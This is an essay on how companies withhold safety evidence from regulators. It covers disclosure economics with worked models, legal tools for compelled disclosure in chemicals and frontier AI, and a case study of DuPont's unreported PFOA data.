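# Imposed ignorance: how companies withhold safety knowledge, and the legal routes to compel disclosure

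## Withheld safety knowledge: the two cases and the legal tools

Withheld safety knowledge is evidence about a product's dangers that its maker has but regulators, courts or the public lack. It arises easily because in most industries the maker runs the safety tests, pays for them and owns the results. Regulators then judge the product largely on what the maker hands over. The problem is old in chemicals and medicines, and it has returned with artificial intelligence (AI), where a few companies train systems that outsiders cannot afford to rebuild and sometimes do not know about.

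Two invented examples show why it matters whether a regulator knows that withheld information exists. In the first, a chemical company mentions in a brochure that it has tested a solvent on rats for two years. The regulator asks for the full report, and the company refuses, calling the results confidential. Because the regulator knows about the report, it can identify it, draw conclusions from the refusal and take the matter to a judge. In the second, a company runs the same kind of test, finds tumours and files the results away without telling anyone. Its regulator doesn't know to ask for the results. As far as it can tell, no test was done, and it may see no reason to worry about the solvent.

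Both regulators suffer from *imposed ignorance*, in which regulators or the public lack knowledge because a private party controls the information. The refused report is *known withholding*, in which outsiders know the evidence exists but cannot see it. The silent test is *unknown withholding*, in which outsiders do not know the evidence exists and so cannot ask for it. A company may also hold *unexamined evidence*, which is evidence of a danger that nobody at the company has noticed in its own records. It may be in customer complaints that nobody has sorted by cause, or in computer system logs that no engineer has read. In this case the company is as ignorant as its regulator, but only the company can examine the records.

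Real cases don't always fit neatly into one category. A regulator may know of a document that the public has never heard of, and a leak can turn unknown withholding into known withholding. Outsiders also often know that a type of evidence exists without knowing of any specific item. For example, most people assume that carmakers run crash tests, but few could name a particular test. This partial knowledge matters a good deal for what the law can do.

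### Asking and telling

Lawmakers have three kinds of tool against imposed ignorance. A *reporting duty* requires a company to tell an authority certain facts before anyone asks. An *access right* entitles a regulator or researcher to obtain data or documents, or to test a system. *Compelled disclosure* is the widest term and covers any disclosure a company makes because a law, an authority or a court requires it. It includes reporting duties, access rights and demands that arise in a particular dispute. In the United States, such demands include the civil investigative demand, which is a subpoena an agency issues before any lawsuit to obtain documents, written answers or testimony, and discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents.

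Access rights, subpoenas and discovery all depend on somebody asking, and nobody can ask for something they don't know exists. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe this problem in a US federal bill of September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would let the Department of Energy obtain a developer's code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) on request. Few access rights go deeper, but the department would first have to know that a company had a system powerful enough to fall under the Act, and often only the company knows that. Users, journalists, researchers and rivals all provide signals about a model that is on sale, but not about one that is used only inside the company. The bill also bans deployment without cooperation, but it defines deployment as release outside the developer's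 custody, so the ban would not cover internal use. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could run a highly capable internal system for years in breach of the bill, and that only a whistleblower or an eventual release would reveal it.

A request can cover more than a single document, which reduces the problem. A regulator can demand every test that a company has run on a certain solvent, and a plaintiff can ask for all internal correspondence about it. Either request may turn up a withheld report that the requester had never heard of, or complaints that nobody at the company had recognized as a warning. But the request still has to start from a product, a company or an injury that someone outside the company knows about. Discovery also tends to start late, because a plaintiff needs grounds to sue, usually harm that has already occurred. A regulator whose access right includes testing can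 produce its own evidence without relying on the company's files.

Of the three tools, a reporting duty is in principle best suited to revealing a test that nobody outside the company has heard of, because outsiders don't have to identify the information first. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), an early proposal for such a duty in AI, also aimed to push developers towards better safety practice and show governments which risks they were best placed to handle. The duty's weakness is that someone who works for the company decides whether it applies.

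In its voluntary Frontier Safety Framework, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), Google says it aims to inform governments if it assesses that a model has reached a critical capability level posing "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". Google therefore judges whether the model has reached that level, whether its own safeguards are adequate, whether the remaining risk is material and what information is relevant. A statute can make notification mandatory but may still leave much of this judgement to the developer. Kwon and Casper found such discretion in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for a fresh assessment when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that changes have materially undermined its earlier safety case. If a model changes slightly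 every day, one day's changes may never be large enough to give the developer such grounds.

Legislators can leave less to judgement by requiring a report whenever a specified event occurs, such as the start of a test, whether or not anyone has concluded that there is a danger. The drawback is that this produces more reports. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and Meta, warned in a 2026 issue brief that reporting channels can be too broad for anyone to act on, or too narrow for meaningful oversight. Its members have an interest in short lists of reportable events, but an agency with a small staff would still have trouble finding one alarming result among thousands of routine ones.

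This kind of reporting duty does almost nothing to reveal unexamined evidence, because a company cannot report a danger that nobody in it has noticed. The duty may even make such evidence more common. If knowing about a danger obliges a company to report it and perhaps then leads to a lawsuit, a cautious manager has a reason not to look. A manager who already knows may likewise have a reason to stay silent, a choice that economists have modelled formally.

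### Ignorance by other means

Companies can also keep people ignorant without hiding documents. *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (Ezell and Bucknall, 2025) draws on the history of tobacco, pharmaceuticals and chemicals to distinguish four practices by which firms can obstruct knowledge of risk. These practices concern what research gets done, who sees it, how credible it looks and whether the firm acknowledges the risk. Ezell and Bucknall claim only that AI developers often control how risk information is produced and shared, and may have incentives to conceal or distort it.

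The tobacco part of that history also shaped *agnotology*, the study of how people produce and maintain ignorance. The linguist Iain Boal coined the word in 1992 at the request of the historian of science Robert Proctor. In the opening chapter of Proctor and Schiebinger's *Agnotology* (2008), Proctor distinguished ignorance as a native state (what nobody has found out yet) from ignorance through selective attention and ignorance as a "strategic ploy". Imposed ignorance belongs mostly in the last category, and Proctor begins his discussion of strategic ploys with trade secrets. Peter Galison, a historian of physics who studies government secrecy, similarly described agnotology as "the structure of impressed ignorance" in his dialogue with Proctor, *Agnotology in Action*. "Imposed ignorance" itself is a convenient label rather than an established term in this literature.

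Proctor's accounts of the cigarette makers supply an example for each of Ezell and Bucknall's practices.

| Practice | What cigarette makers did | What a disclosure rule can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Information generation: influencing what research people do, and how | Paid for work on viruses, genes and stress, and for very little on cigarettes | Nothing, if nobody ran the study that mattered |
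| Information visibility: controlling who sees results, inside the firm and outside | Described their research council as a "front" and a "shield" in secret papers | Most, since this is withholding in the strict sense |
| Perceived credibility: shaping how far people trust the evidence | Dismissed epidemiology as "mere statistics" and tests on mice as irrelevant to humans | Little, since the evidence is already public, though internal papers can expose the tactic |
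| Acknowledgment: avoiding or limiting recognition of a risk | Maintained for decades that nobody had proved the harm | Little, if the duty begins only when the firm recognises a risk |

The tobacco industry produced much of this ignorance by funding research. According to Galison and Proctor, it spent $450 million through its Council for Tobacco Research between 1954 and the 1990s. The grants led to more than 7,000 papers, and scientists who received them went on to win at least ten Nobel Prizes. The bias was in the choice of topics, so no single paper reveals it. Proctor could show the intent only from the whole body of funded work and the industry's own documents. Because the council generally let its grantees publish what they liked, a law requiring publication of all those studies would have changed very little.

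Ezell and Bucknall's seven policy options go well beyond disclosure: better scientific oversight, changes to liability and immunity rules, risk assessment outside the firm, narrower confidentiality protections, protection for whistleblowers and others who report risks, wider legal privileges, and mandatory experiments. Outside assessment and mandatory experiments can create evidence that a firm would never have sought. Whistleblower protection is most relevant to unknown withholding, because an insider may be the only person who knows that a report exists and is willing to mention it.

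Another option on the list is to widen legal privileges, which let a party keep certain communications out of court. The argument for this is that an engineer who expects a frank memo to become a trial exhibit will not write it. Wider privileges may therefore encourage candour within the firm but let outsiders see less, which conflicts with the option of narrowing confidentiality. They make most sense where firms are avoiding the creation of evidence, and least where firms already have the evidence and are withholding it.

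### What AI developers know

The sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has applied Proctor's idea to AI under the name "algorithmic agnotology". In her Tech Policy Lab *Distinguished Lecture* (2025), she named technical obscurantism and selective transparency among its methods. In her summary for Harvard University's *2026 History of Science Frederick A. Jakobiec Public Lecture*, she argues that AI companies blur the line between what more research could reveal and what is inherently unknowable, so that a decision to stay opaque looks like a property of the technology. Her essay *Field Theory* (2026) also treats opacity as a political and economic strategy that commercial incentives make profitable.

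Nelson works from company statements, media coverage and scholarly literature, which are good evidence of how companies talk about uncertainty but weaker evidence of what they have in their files. Some of the uncertainty is real and not a result of withholding, because nobody has the answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of research on general-purpose AI, notes that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour, and that pre-release tests predict real-world behaviour poorly.

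The review then turns to information asymmetries, which would remain even if science closed the gaps. A developer can look up the contents of its training data, the safety problems its staff found while building a model, and the model's scores on in-house tests. Outsiders see only part of this. Training data matters for safety as well as for copyright. Researchers have found that filtering the data can keep a model from acquiring dangerous capabilities, such as knowledge about biological threats, so an auditor who cannot learn what a model was trained on has a harder time judging what it may produce. The review also says that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test for and monitor emerging risks, and about how well their safeguards work.

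Independent research can fill less of this gap than it did for tobacco. Epidemiologists could count lung cancers without the cigarette makers' help. Outside researchers can test a released AI model but cannot afford to repeat its training. By the review's estimate, the cost of training the leading models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest training runs will cost over $1 billion by 2027.

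*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) predicted that the information gap between governments and the private sector would widen unless governments built their own means of measuring AI systems. Part of that gap now concerns models that outsiders cannot test at all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that leading companies have internal systems more capable than any they offer to the public. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers describe these models' capabilities, uses and safeguards, and how the company governs them. Without such disclosure, outsiders may not know that a model exists.

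### Good reasons for secrecy

Companies keep many secrets for reasons other than hiding danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that developers have legitimate reasons to say little about their training data, including intellectual property, competition and the security of their models. Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret and whose owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The AI company xAI has relied on that protection in challenging a California disclosure law. A test report that explains exactly how a model helped to plan an attack, or which wording got past its safeguards, could serve as instructions for an attacker. Incident records may contain users' private conversations. Proctor himself counts privacy as a form of "sanctioned ignorance" and points out that courts deliberately keep some facts from jurors to prevent bias.

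Secrecy can even improve the evidence. A developer that knew the test prompts in advance could prepare its model for them, and the score would then mean little. MLCommons, which runs the AILuminate benchmark, holds back reserve sets of prompts so that it can rotate them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a post in which three Google DeepMind employees stressed that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts.

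Most of these are reasons for keeping certain contents from certain readers, and they are much weaker as reasons for concealing from a regulator that the evidence exists. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019), on the ethics of dangerous research, drew the same distinction. It argued that hiding the existence of some kinds of dangerous knowledge from the public is not automatically appropriate, because society cannot prepare defences against something it has never heard of. If a company admits that it has a report and gives its reason for withholding it, others can dispute the reason. There are exceptions. News that a laboratory has found a new way to break a widely used safeguard may prompt others to look for it, and a competitor can infer what a company plans to sell from the fact that it ran a test.

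Confidential disclosure to a regulator or an auditor meets many of these objections. One is that openness about internal AI research might spur rivals to race harder. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* acknowledges this risk but considers it minimal compared with the gain in external oversight. AVERI, an organisation that the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, argues that credible audits depend on deep and secure access to non-public information. It endorsed the Illinois bill that became SB 315, and MINT Research describes such access as becoming a legal obligation. But Kwon and Casper warn that a regulator who receives only a company's summary, without the underlying evaluation data, has to trust the company's description of its own systems.

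## Why silence pays when outsiders do not know the evidence exists

A company that finds a danger in its product can say nothing if it has no duty to report it. Whether silence helps the company depends on what outsiders infer from it. In models that economists have developed since the early 1980s, mostly about sellers and buyers, a company gains almost nothing by withholding a result that everyone knows it has, but it can gain a lot when outsiders are not sure the result exists.

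### When everyone knows the firm has a result

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained the reasoning with boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller may label the box vaguely or not at all but may not lie, because buyers can count the apples later. Suppose the label promises at least six apples. If the box held seven, the seller would have promised at least seven and charged more, so buyers conclude that it holds exactly six. By the same logic, they conclude that a box with no label is empty. Since buyers assume the worst that the label allows, the seller does best to print the true number.

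Economists call this process *unravelling*, and it is easier to follow with many firms. Suppose every firm has tested its product and holds a safety score between 0 (dangerous) and 1 (safe), with all scores equally likely. At first, only firms that scored above 0.8 publish. Outsiders then know that a silent firm scored between 0 and 0.8, so they treat its score as 0.4, the average for that range. Every firm between 0.4 and 0.8 would now do better by publishing. Once those firms publish, the average among the silent firms falls to 0.2, which gives firms between 0.2 and 0.4 a reason to publish too. This continues until only a firm with the worst possible score has nothing to gain by publishing. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* applies the same argument to students deciding whether to reveal their grades.

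In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. Buyers respond with what Milgrom called "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything the salesman withholds is as unfavourable as it could be, so his best reply is to disclose everything. Milgrom thought such models could also describe a regulated firm trying to influence its regulator.

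Both models of unravelling depend on what buyers know about the seller. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom pointed out that his buyers can in effect check the statement "I have reported everything I know". The result therefore applies when buyers know that the seller is withholding something, as with the refused rat study in the earlier example, but not when they don't know the evidence exists, as with the silent test. If unravelling worked everywhere, a law against lying would be enough without reporting duties.

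### When the firm may have nothing to show

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) asks why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would not hurt their firm's future earnings. One explanation is that investors don't know whether the manager has any information. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) develops this explanation further. A silent manager may be hiding bad news or may have no news. Because a manager with no news can't prove it, investors can't tell the two apart, and a manager with bad news can keep it hidden.

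The safety scores show how much room this gives them. Suppose now that each firm holds a result with probability *q*, and that outsiders know *q* but not which firms have results. A firm with a result publishes it if the score is above some threshold *t* and otherwise stays silent. Two groups are then silent:

- Firms with no result make up a share 1 − *q* of all firms, and their products would score ½ on average.
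- Firms hiding a result make up a share *qt*, and their average score is *t*/2, halfway between 0 and the threshold.

Outsiders cannot tell the groups apart, so they treat every silent firm as having the average score of both together:

average score of silent firms = [(1 − *q*)/2 + *qt*²/2] ÷ [(1 − *q*) + *qt*]

A firm whose score is exactly *t* must be indifferent between publishing, which earns it a rating of *t*, and silence, which earns it this average. Setting the average equal to *t* and multiplying out gives

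*qt*² + 2(1 − *q*)*t* − (1 − *q*) = 0

The positive solution is *t* = [√(1 − *q*) − (1 − *q*)]/*q*, which simplifies to

*t* = √(1 − *q*) / (1 + √(1 − *q*))

Because all scores are equally likely, among firms that have a result, *t* is also the share that withhold it. By the same algebra, √(1 − *q*) of all firms are silent, and 1 − √(1 − *q*) of the silent firms are withholding a result.

| Chance that a firm has a result (*q*) | Firms with a result that stay silent (*t*) | All firms that are silent | Silent firms that are hiding a result |
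|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 24% | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 9% | 10% | 90% |

Even slight doubt about whether a firm has evidence can let it hide bad results. When outsiders are 99% sure that a firm has tested its product, firms still hide the worst 9% of results. Outsiders know that nine out of ten silent firms are withholding something, but the tenth has no results to hide and an average product. This raises the whole group's rating to 0.09, which is higher than the hiding firms deserve. To halve the hidden share, outsiders would have to cut their remaining doubt to about a quarter of its size.

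Outsiders in the model rate the silent group correctly on average, but they can't tell which of its products are dangerous. At *q* = 0.5, a firm with a score of 0.05 gets the same rating, 0.41, as a firm that has never run a test. This also hurts the untested firm, because its product would score 0.5 on average.

Smith thinks the model fits drug trials well because their results are verifiable, greatly affect a company's value and arrive at times outsiders can't predict. The model fits earnings forecasts less well, since a firm almost certainly knows something about its own earnings. Product safety seems closer to drug trials, since outsiders seldom know whether a company ran a particular test or when it got the results.

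### Proof that a test took place

If outsiders learn that a particular firm holds a result, perhaps from a laboratory's invoice or a former employee's remark, *q* becomes 1 for that firm. It can no longer pass for a firm that never tested, and unravelling begins even if nobody has a right to see the result. A regulator with no power to demand results can therefore still gain a good deal from a list of the tests that companies have started, which is the idea behind registers of clinical trials.

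How much managers disclose depends on what investors might discover when a manager stays silent. Ebert and Schneider (2017), in *Is there more voluntary disclosure if investors are better informed?*, compared two cases. If investors sometimes discover that a silent manager has information, but not what it is, managers disclose more, because a manager who is caught gets the low rating of all those who hide something. If investors sometimes discover the information itself, managers disclose less, because a manager who is caught gets the rating the firm deserves, which disclosure would have brought anyway, and so loses nothing by trying to hide it.

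For the safety scores at *q* = 0.5, 41% of firms with a result stay silent. That share falls to 30% if outsiders have an even chance of learning that a result exists, but rises to 45% if they have an even chance of learning the score itself. Such leaks are not harmful, because outsiders would find half of the withheld scores themselves, leaving only about 22% of results hidden. However, a regulator should not expect the threat of leaks to make companies disclose more.

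Bad news from another source can also lead a company to disclose a result it has withheld. In Jung and Kwon's model, investors may learn something bad about a firm independently, and a manager whose own information is less bad than investors now fear has a reason to publish it. Publishing it also reveals that the manager had the information all along. An accident could similarly prompt a company to publish a mediocre test result, but a company whose result confirmed the public's fears would still withhold it.

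### When suspicion is not enough

Even for a test that everyone knows about, unravelling requires conditions that are often not met. One is that outsiders can verify a result once they see it. Grossman contrasted a diamond's weight, which a third party can check cheaply, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Many safety results fall between the two. Another laboratory can repeat a rat study at some expense, but nobody outside an AI company can repeat a test on a model the company uses only internally.

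Outsiders also need to know how many results exist. Milgrom considered a buyer who has time for only some of the salesman's data. The salesman reports the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. A regulator who sees five good results and knows that the company ran forty tests can reason the same way, but one who believes there were only five tests will be reassured.

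Publishing a test report may also have a cost, such as helping competitors. In models Smith presents, a firm publishes only if the better rating is worth more than this cost. If everyone knows the safety scores exist and the cost is 0.1 on the same scale, firms that scored below 0.2 stay silent. Some of these firms have little to hide, so a company that pleads trade secrecy may be telling the truth. Proof that a test exists therefore works best when the company can show the result to a regulator in confidence, which lowers the cost.

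Outsiders also have to draw the inference from silence and be able to act on it. A buyer who distrusts a silent seller can pay less. But a regulator who must defend a ban in court usually needs more than a company's silence, and people who live near a factory have no say in the price of what it makes. The models therefore probably understate how well silence works against regulators and the public. They may overstate it in one respect, though. Smith notes that managers disclose bad news about earnings more often than the models can explain, perhaps to build a reputation for candour or to avoid lawsuits.

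The basic models leave out the penalties that lawsuits can impose. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) finds that higher damages can lead to less disclosure. In its model, a seller who withholds information may have to pay buyers a multiple of what they overpaid. If the chance of detection is one in four and the multiple is two, the seller expects to pay out half of what it gains by staying silent, so it still comes out ahead. Buyers also expect some compensation if they have been deceived, so they pay more for a product whose seller says nothing, which makes silence more attractive. In the safety-score example at *q* = 0.5, such damages would raise the silent share from 41% to 45%.

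The result depends on who receives the money and how a court sets the amount. A fixed fine paid to the state does not reassure buyers. If its expected cost were 0.1 on the scale of the scores, the silent share would fall to 32%. Firms with results just below the threshold would disclose them, because they gain little from silence, but firms with the worst results would still hide them, because they gain the most. To make those firms disclose, the penalty has to exceed, on average, what they gain by hiding the results, and that gain is largest where detection is least likely.

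### Does forced disclosure discourage testing?

Requiring companies to publish whatever they know could reveal the worst results, which voluntary disclosure leaves hidden, but it may also lead companies to choose to know less. This is the main economic objection to such a requirement, and the example shows how strong the effect could be. At *q* = 0.5, an untested firm gets a rating of 0.41 under voluntary disclosure. A firm that runs a test can hide a bad score, so its rating never falls below 0.41 and averages 0.59. The test therefore raises the firm's rating by an average of 0.17 (calculated before rounding). Under mandatory disclosure, a tested firm gets its true score, which averages 0.5, and outsiders also rate an untested firm at 0.5. The test no longer raises the firm's rating on average, so a firm that has to pay for it won't run it.

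*Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) is an early treatment of this incentive, but it does not support the objection as applied to sellers. Shavell found that people have too much reason to gather information when disclosure is voluntary, and that a duty to disclose is desirable for sellers. Only buyers, such as a company that suspects there is oil under someone's land, may need the freedom to keep quiet.

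*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) reaches a less settled conclusion for product safety. Either rule can be better for society, and the model offers no simple way to tell which will be. Firms in the model set prices, so a test keeps some value even under mandatory disclosure, because a firm can adjust its price to the result. But firms capture only part of consumers' benefit from the information (half, if demand falls in a straight line as price rises), so they tend to test too little. Letting firms hide bad results partly corrects this by making tests more attractive. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (2020) finds that if owners already know more than buyers before they investigate, as a manufacturer usually does, mandatory disclosure no longer gives the ideal result, and voluntary disclosure is sometimes more efficient.

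In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the extra tests are beneficial because more firms discover that their products are safe and publish the fact, and consumers then buy products they would otherwise have avoided. The worst results remain secret, so a regulator mainly concerned with catching the few very dangerous products would lose more from the secrecy than it gained from the extra tests. However, firms in the model cannot improve a product after testing it. A real company that privately discovers a fault may well repair it, and a rule that discouraged the test would then lead to deaths.

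If a company must pay for all the harm its product causes, whether or not it was careless, Polinsky and Shavell find that mandatory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect. Consumers don't need the information because they expect full compensation, and the company uses it to set the price. If consumers can also take precautions, the company has a reason to publish bad news so that they will be careful. This works only if victims can prove the cause and the company can afford to pay, which is doubtful for a disease that appears decades later or for a very large accident.

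### Requiring the test as well

The objection depends on companies being free not to test. Polinsky and Shavell themselves say that mandatory disclosure would be desirable if the government could perfectly regulate how firms gather information. A testing requirement also makes silence less ambiguous, because outsiders know that every law-abiding firm has a result and can treat a missing report as a reason for suspicion.

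A regulator can only require tests that it has thought of. Polinsky and Shavell give two American examples. Bicycle makers had to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and did not have to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers had to expose their products to a flame for 30 minutes, but not for longer, and did not have to test whether the smoke is poisonous.

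*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proposes a broader requirement for AI. It responds to politicians and researchers who want strong evidence of harm before governments regulate. It argues that thin evidence may be a reason to delay rules on what developers can build, but is a reason to hurry with rules that produce evidence. The paper lists 15 goals for such rules. Developers would have to register their most advanced systems, whether or not they release them, so regulators would know the systems exist. They would also have to assess the risks themselves, commission an independent assessment, monitor their systems after release and report serious incidents. The authorities would see the complete documents, and the public would see redacted versions.

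Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies about engineers who report design faults by email, for fear that a frank message will become a trial exhibit. They also cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a 1981 American appeal decision, as a case that a company lost after discussing a risk internally. They argue that companies will avoid documentation if it is optional, but that if it is compulsory and outsiders can inspect it, a company that has recorded a danger will find it hard to justify doing nothing. They call this the "Duty to Due Diligence from Discoverable Documentation of Dangerous Deeds", or 7D effect.

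Legal advice and a single court case show that the incentive exists but not how often companies act on it. The proposal is still a better answer to the testing objection than a duty to disclose alone, because a company could no longer protect itself by not looking for risks. It would also bring some unexamined evidence to light, since staff would have to read their own records to write a risk assessment. A developer could still control how hard it looks, and a weak test that finds nothing satisfies a paperwork requirement as well as a thorough one. The independent assessments address this problem, and so does a proposal to let courts compare a defendant's documents with those of its peers, so that sparse documentation would count against the company. None of the seven jurisdictions that Casper and colleagues surveyed in February 2025 gave courts that power.

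Casper and colleagues expect developers to complain about the burden, and reply that the leading companies had already promised some of the most demanding items, such as risk assessments. They respond to the fear that the documents would lead to stricter regulation later by saying this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers.

Someone also has to check that the file is complete. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can at least sometimes find out whether a firm has information about a risk, while a private auditor cannot. Their reason is that the state can take testimony under oath and issue subpoenas backed by criminal penalties.

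## DuPont and PFOA: a duty to report that the company applied to itself

Section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 applies to anyone who makes, processes or distributes a chemical. A company that obtains information which "reasonably supports the conclusion" that its chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment must immediately inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The only exception is when the company knows that EPA already has adequate information. This duty should work even when nobody outside a company knows it is withholding evidence, yet DuPont kept evidence about PFOA, a chemical it used to make Teflon, from EPA for almost twenty years.

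### Who decides what is reportable

The Act does not define "substantial risk", but under EPA's guidance it depends on how serious the effect is and how likely it is to occur. For contamination outside emergencies, EPA's *TSCA Section 8(e); Notification of Substantial Risk; Policy Clarification and Reporting Guidance* (2003) calls for a report when a chemical known to cause serious harm has spread widely without anyone suspecting it, and people or wildlife have been significantly exposed or probably will be. Finding a chemical in water does not by itself require a report.

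"Immediately" meant within 15 working days until 2003, and has since meant within 30 calendar days. EPA allows 90 days for reporting non-emergency contamination but expects companies to telephone at once about emergencies. It also warns that companies are not released from the duty if they are negligent or deliberately avoid information, so the duty covers some unexamined evidence, at least in principle. The guidance on how to apply the duty is not binding, although the duty itself is.

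The company is therefore the first to judge whether its evidence supports a conclusion of risk, whether the risk is substantial and whether EPA already knows enough. If it decides against reporting, it doesn't have to tell EPA that it considered the question.

### What DuPont knew

DuPont began using PFOA, also known as C8, in 1951 at its Washington Works plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. It bought the chemical from 3M. Nakayama (2005), then EPA's head of enforcement, set out the agency's case against DuPont in *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order* and attached EPA's formal complaints. This is EPA's account, and no judge ruled on the merits, but much of it is based on DuPont's own documents.

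In March 1981, 3M told DuPont that researchers had seen eye damage in some rat pups in a study of PFOA. Later studies could not reproduce it. That spring DuPont was recording PFOA levels in the blood of eight pregnant employees. One had 0.078 parts per million in her blood, and the umbilical cord blood of her baby, a "normal child" born in April, contained 0.055, which showed that the chemical had crossed the placenta. The baby's level was 11 times the average that EPA later estimated for the US population. According to a DuPont memo from December, a mother whose child had 0.4 parts per million asked whether a baby's liver was more susceptible to damage than an adult's.

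In March 1982, DuPont sent EPA data showing that PFOA crossed the placenta in rats. It did not send the human results.

From 1984 the company also tested drinking water near the plant. That year's samples contained up to 1.5 parts per billion (ppb) of PFOA, and the chemical was in the public supply in both West Virginia and Ohio. A 1988 sample, apparently from the home of the employee who wrote up the results, contained 2.2 ppb, and samples from other homes in 1991 reached 3.9 ppb. In June 1991 DuPont set its own guideline of 1 ppb, a level it expected to have no effect on people exposed 24 hours a day. Seventeen days later it found 2.4 ppb in a new public well 2.7 miles from the plant.

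DuPont did not give EPA the home tap results when it obtained them, but in February 1990 it told the agency's waste programme that the public supply wells in Lubeck, a nearby community, contained PFOA and that DuPont was buying the wells. EPA later complained that the wording suggested a past leak confined to a small area. Even so, EPA knew enough to ask how much PFOA was in the water.

In 1997, EPA used its powers under the plant's waste permit to ask DuPont for "known toxicological information" about PFOA. DuPont replied within the month but left out the blood results from 1981. The request was broad enough to cover those results even though EPA didn't know they existed. But DuPont's staff chose what to include, and EPA had no way of noticing the omission.

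The documents finally came out through private litigation over pollution from the plant. In September and October 2000, DuPont gave the blood and water results to the opposing lawyers, as court discovery required, but still did not send them to EPA. One of those lawyers, Robert Bilott, sent them to the agency on 6 March 2001.

EPA filed its first complaint in July 2004. In September Bilott sent the agency more results showing raised PFOA levels in the blood of twelve residents, which led to a second complaint. During settlement talks DuPont handed over 41 boxes of documents. EPA already had most of the contents, but it found three rat studies from 1997 that it believed DuPont should have reported. The public still could not learn which chemicals the rats had inhaled, because DuPont claimed their names as confidential business information.

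### DuPont's defence

DuPont had considered whether to report the contamination. In January 2000 one of its lawyers wrote to General Electric's plastics business that DuPont had reviewed the presence of PFOA in the environment and found it "not reportable". She gave four reasons, all relying on information that EPA already had:

- 3M had submitted toxicology studies.
- EPA had received a report of discharges into the Ohio River.
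- EPA knew that PFOA had reached the groundwater beneath a waste site at the plant.
- DuPont's letter of 1990 had mentioned the Lubeck wells.

In effect, DuPont was using the exception for facts that EPA already knew. EPA answered that none of these submissions had shown PFOA in people's tap water at levels above DuPont's own guideline, and that 3M's studies did not include the blood results.

DuPont maintained that the blood results only confirmed what the rat data had already shown and did not prove a substantial risk. This argument has some merit, since the document described a normal child and the cord blood figure came from a single birth. But EPA's argument seems stronger, because the agency had no other human evidence that PFOA passed from mother to fetus, and rats and humans eliminate the chemical at very different rates. The Act also requires only that information reasonably support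 a conclusion of risk, which is a lower standard than proof.

The water results are harder to judge because official views of a safe level changed so much. EPA's *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company and The Chemours Company PFOA Settlements* traces the level at which DuPont had to provide clean water or treatment near the plant. In 2002, a team formed under a state order set it at 150 ppb. EPA cut it to 0.5 ppb in 2006, 0.4 in 2009 and 0.07 in 2017. The worst tap result, 3.9 ppb, was far below the 2002 level but nearly eight times the 2006 level. DuPont could fairly argue that the science was unsettled in 1991, but not that its own guideline was. A duty to report that depends on evidence of substantial risk is weakest while experts still disagree about the safe level, which is when a regulator most needs the data.

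### The penalty

In December 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects. EPA (2005) called it the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained under a federal environmental statute. The settlement covered eight alleged violations, seven under section 8(e) and one for the incomplete 1997 answer. DuPont said the settlement closed the matter "without any admission of liability", according to ENR's *DuPont to Pay $10 Million Penalty in Settlement with EPA*.

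The project money included $5 million to test whether nine DuPont products broke down into PFOA, and the rest was for safer chemistry teaching in local schools. The testing was harder than expected, and the last $1.5 million paid for laboratory instruments for two universities.

The penalty was far below the statutory maximum. The Act allowed up to $25,000 for each day a company failed to report, rising to $27,500 in 1997. Nakayama calculated a maximum of $183.8 million for the blood results alone, over 7,204 days. The cash penalty for all eight violations was less than 6% of that.

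Nakayama explained the gap by the risk of losing in court. EPA's policy was to charge the full daily rate only if a company's failure to report had directly disrupted the agency's work on a danger, and one-thirtieth of it otherwise. DuPont could also invoke a five-year limit on claims for civil penalties. EPA replied that each day of silence continued the violation, and decisions of its own appeals board supported that view, but a judge might have disagreed. The penalty would have varied widely depending on the ruling. The fourth amount combines two of Nakayama's calculations; the others follow his account.

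| Possible ruling on the blood results | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| EPA wins every point | $183.8 million |
| Penalties cover only the five years before the complaint | $16.6 million |
| Penalties cover the whole period, but the silence did not directly disrupt EPA's work | $6.1 million |
| Penalties cover only five years, and there was no direct disruption | About $0.55 million |
| EPA sued too late | Nothing |

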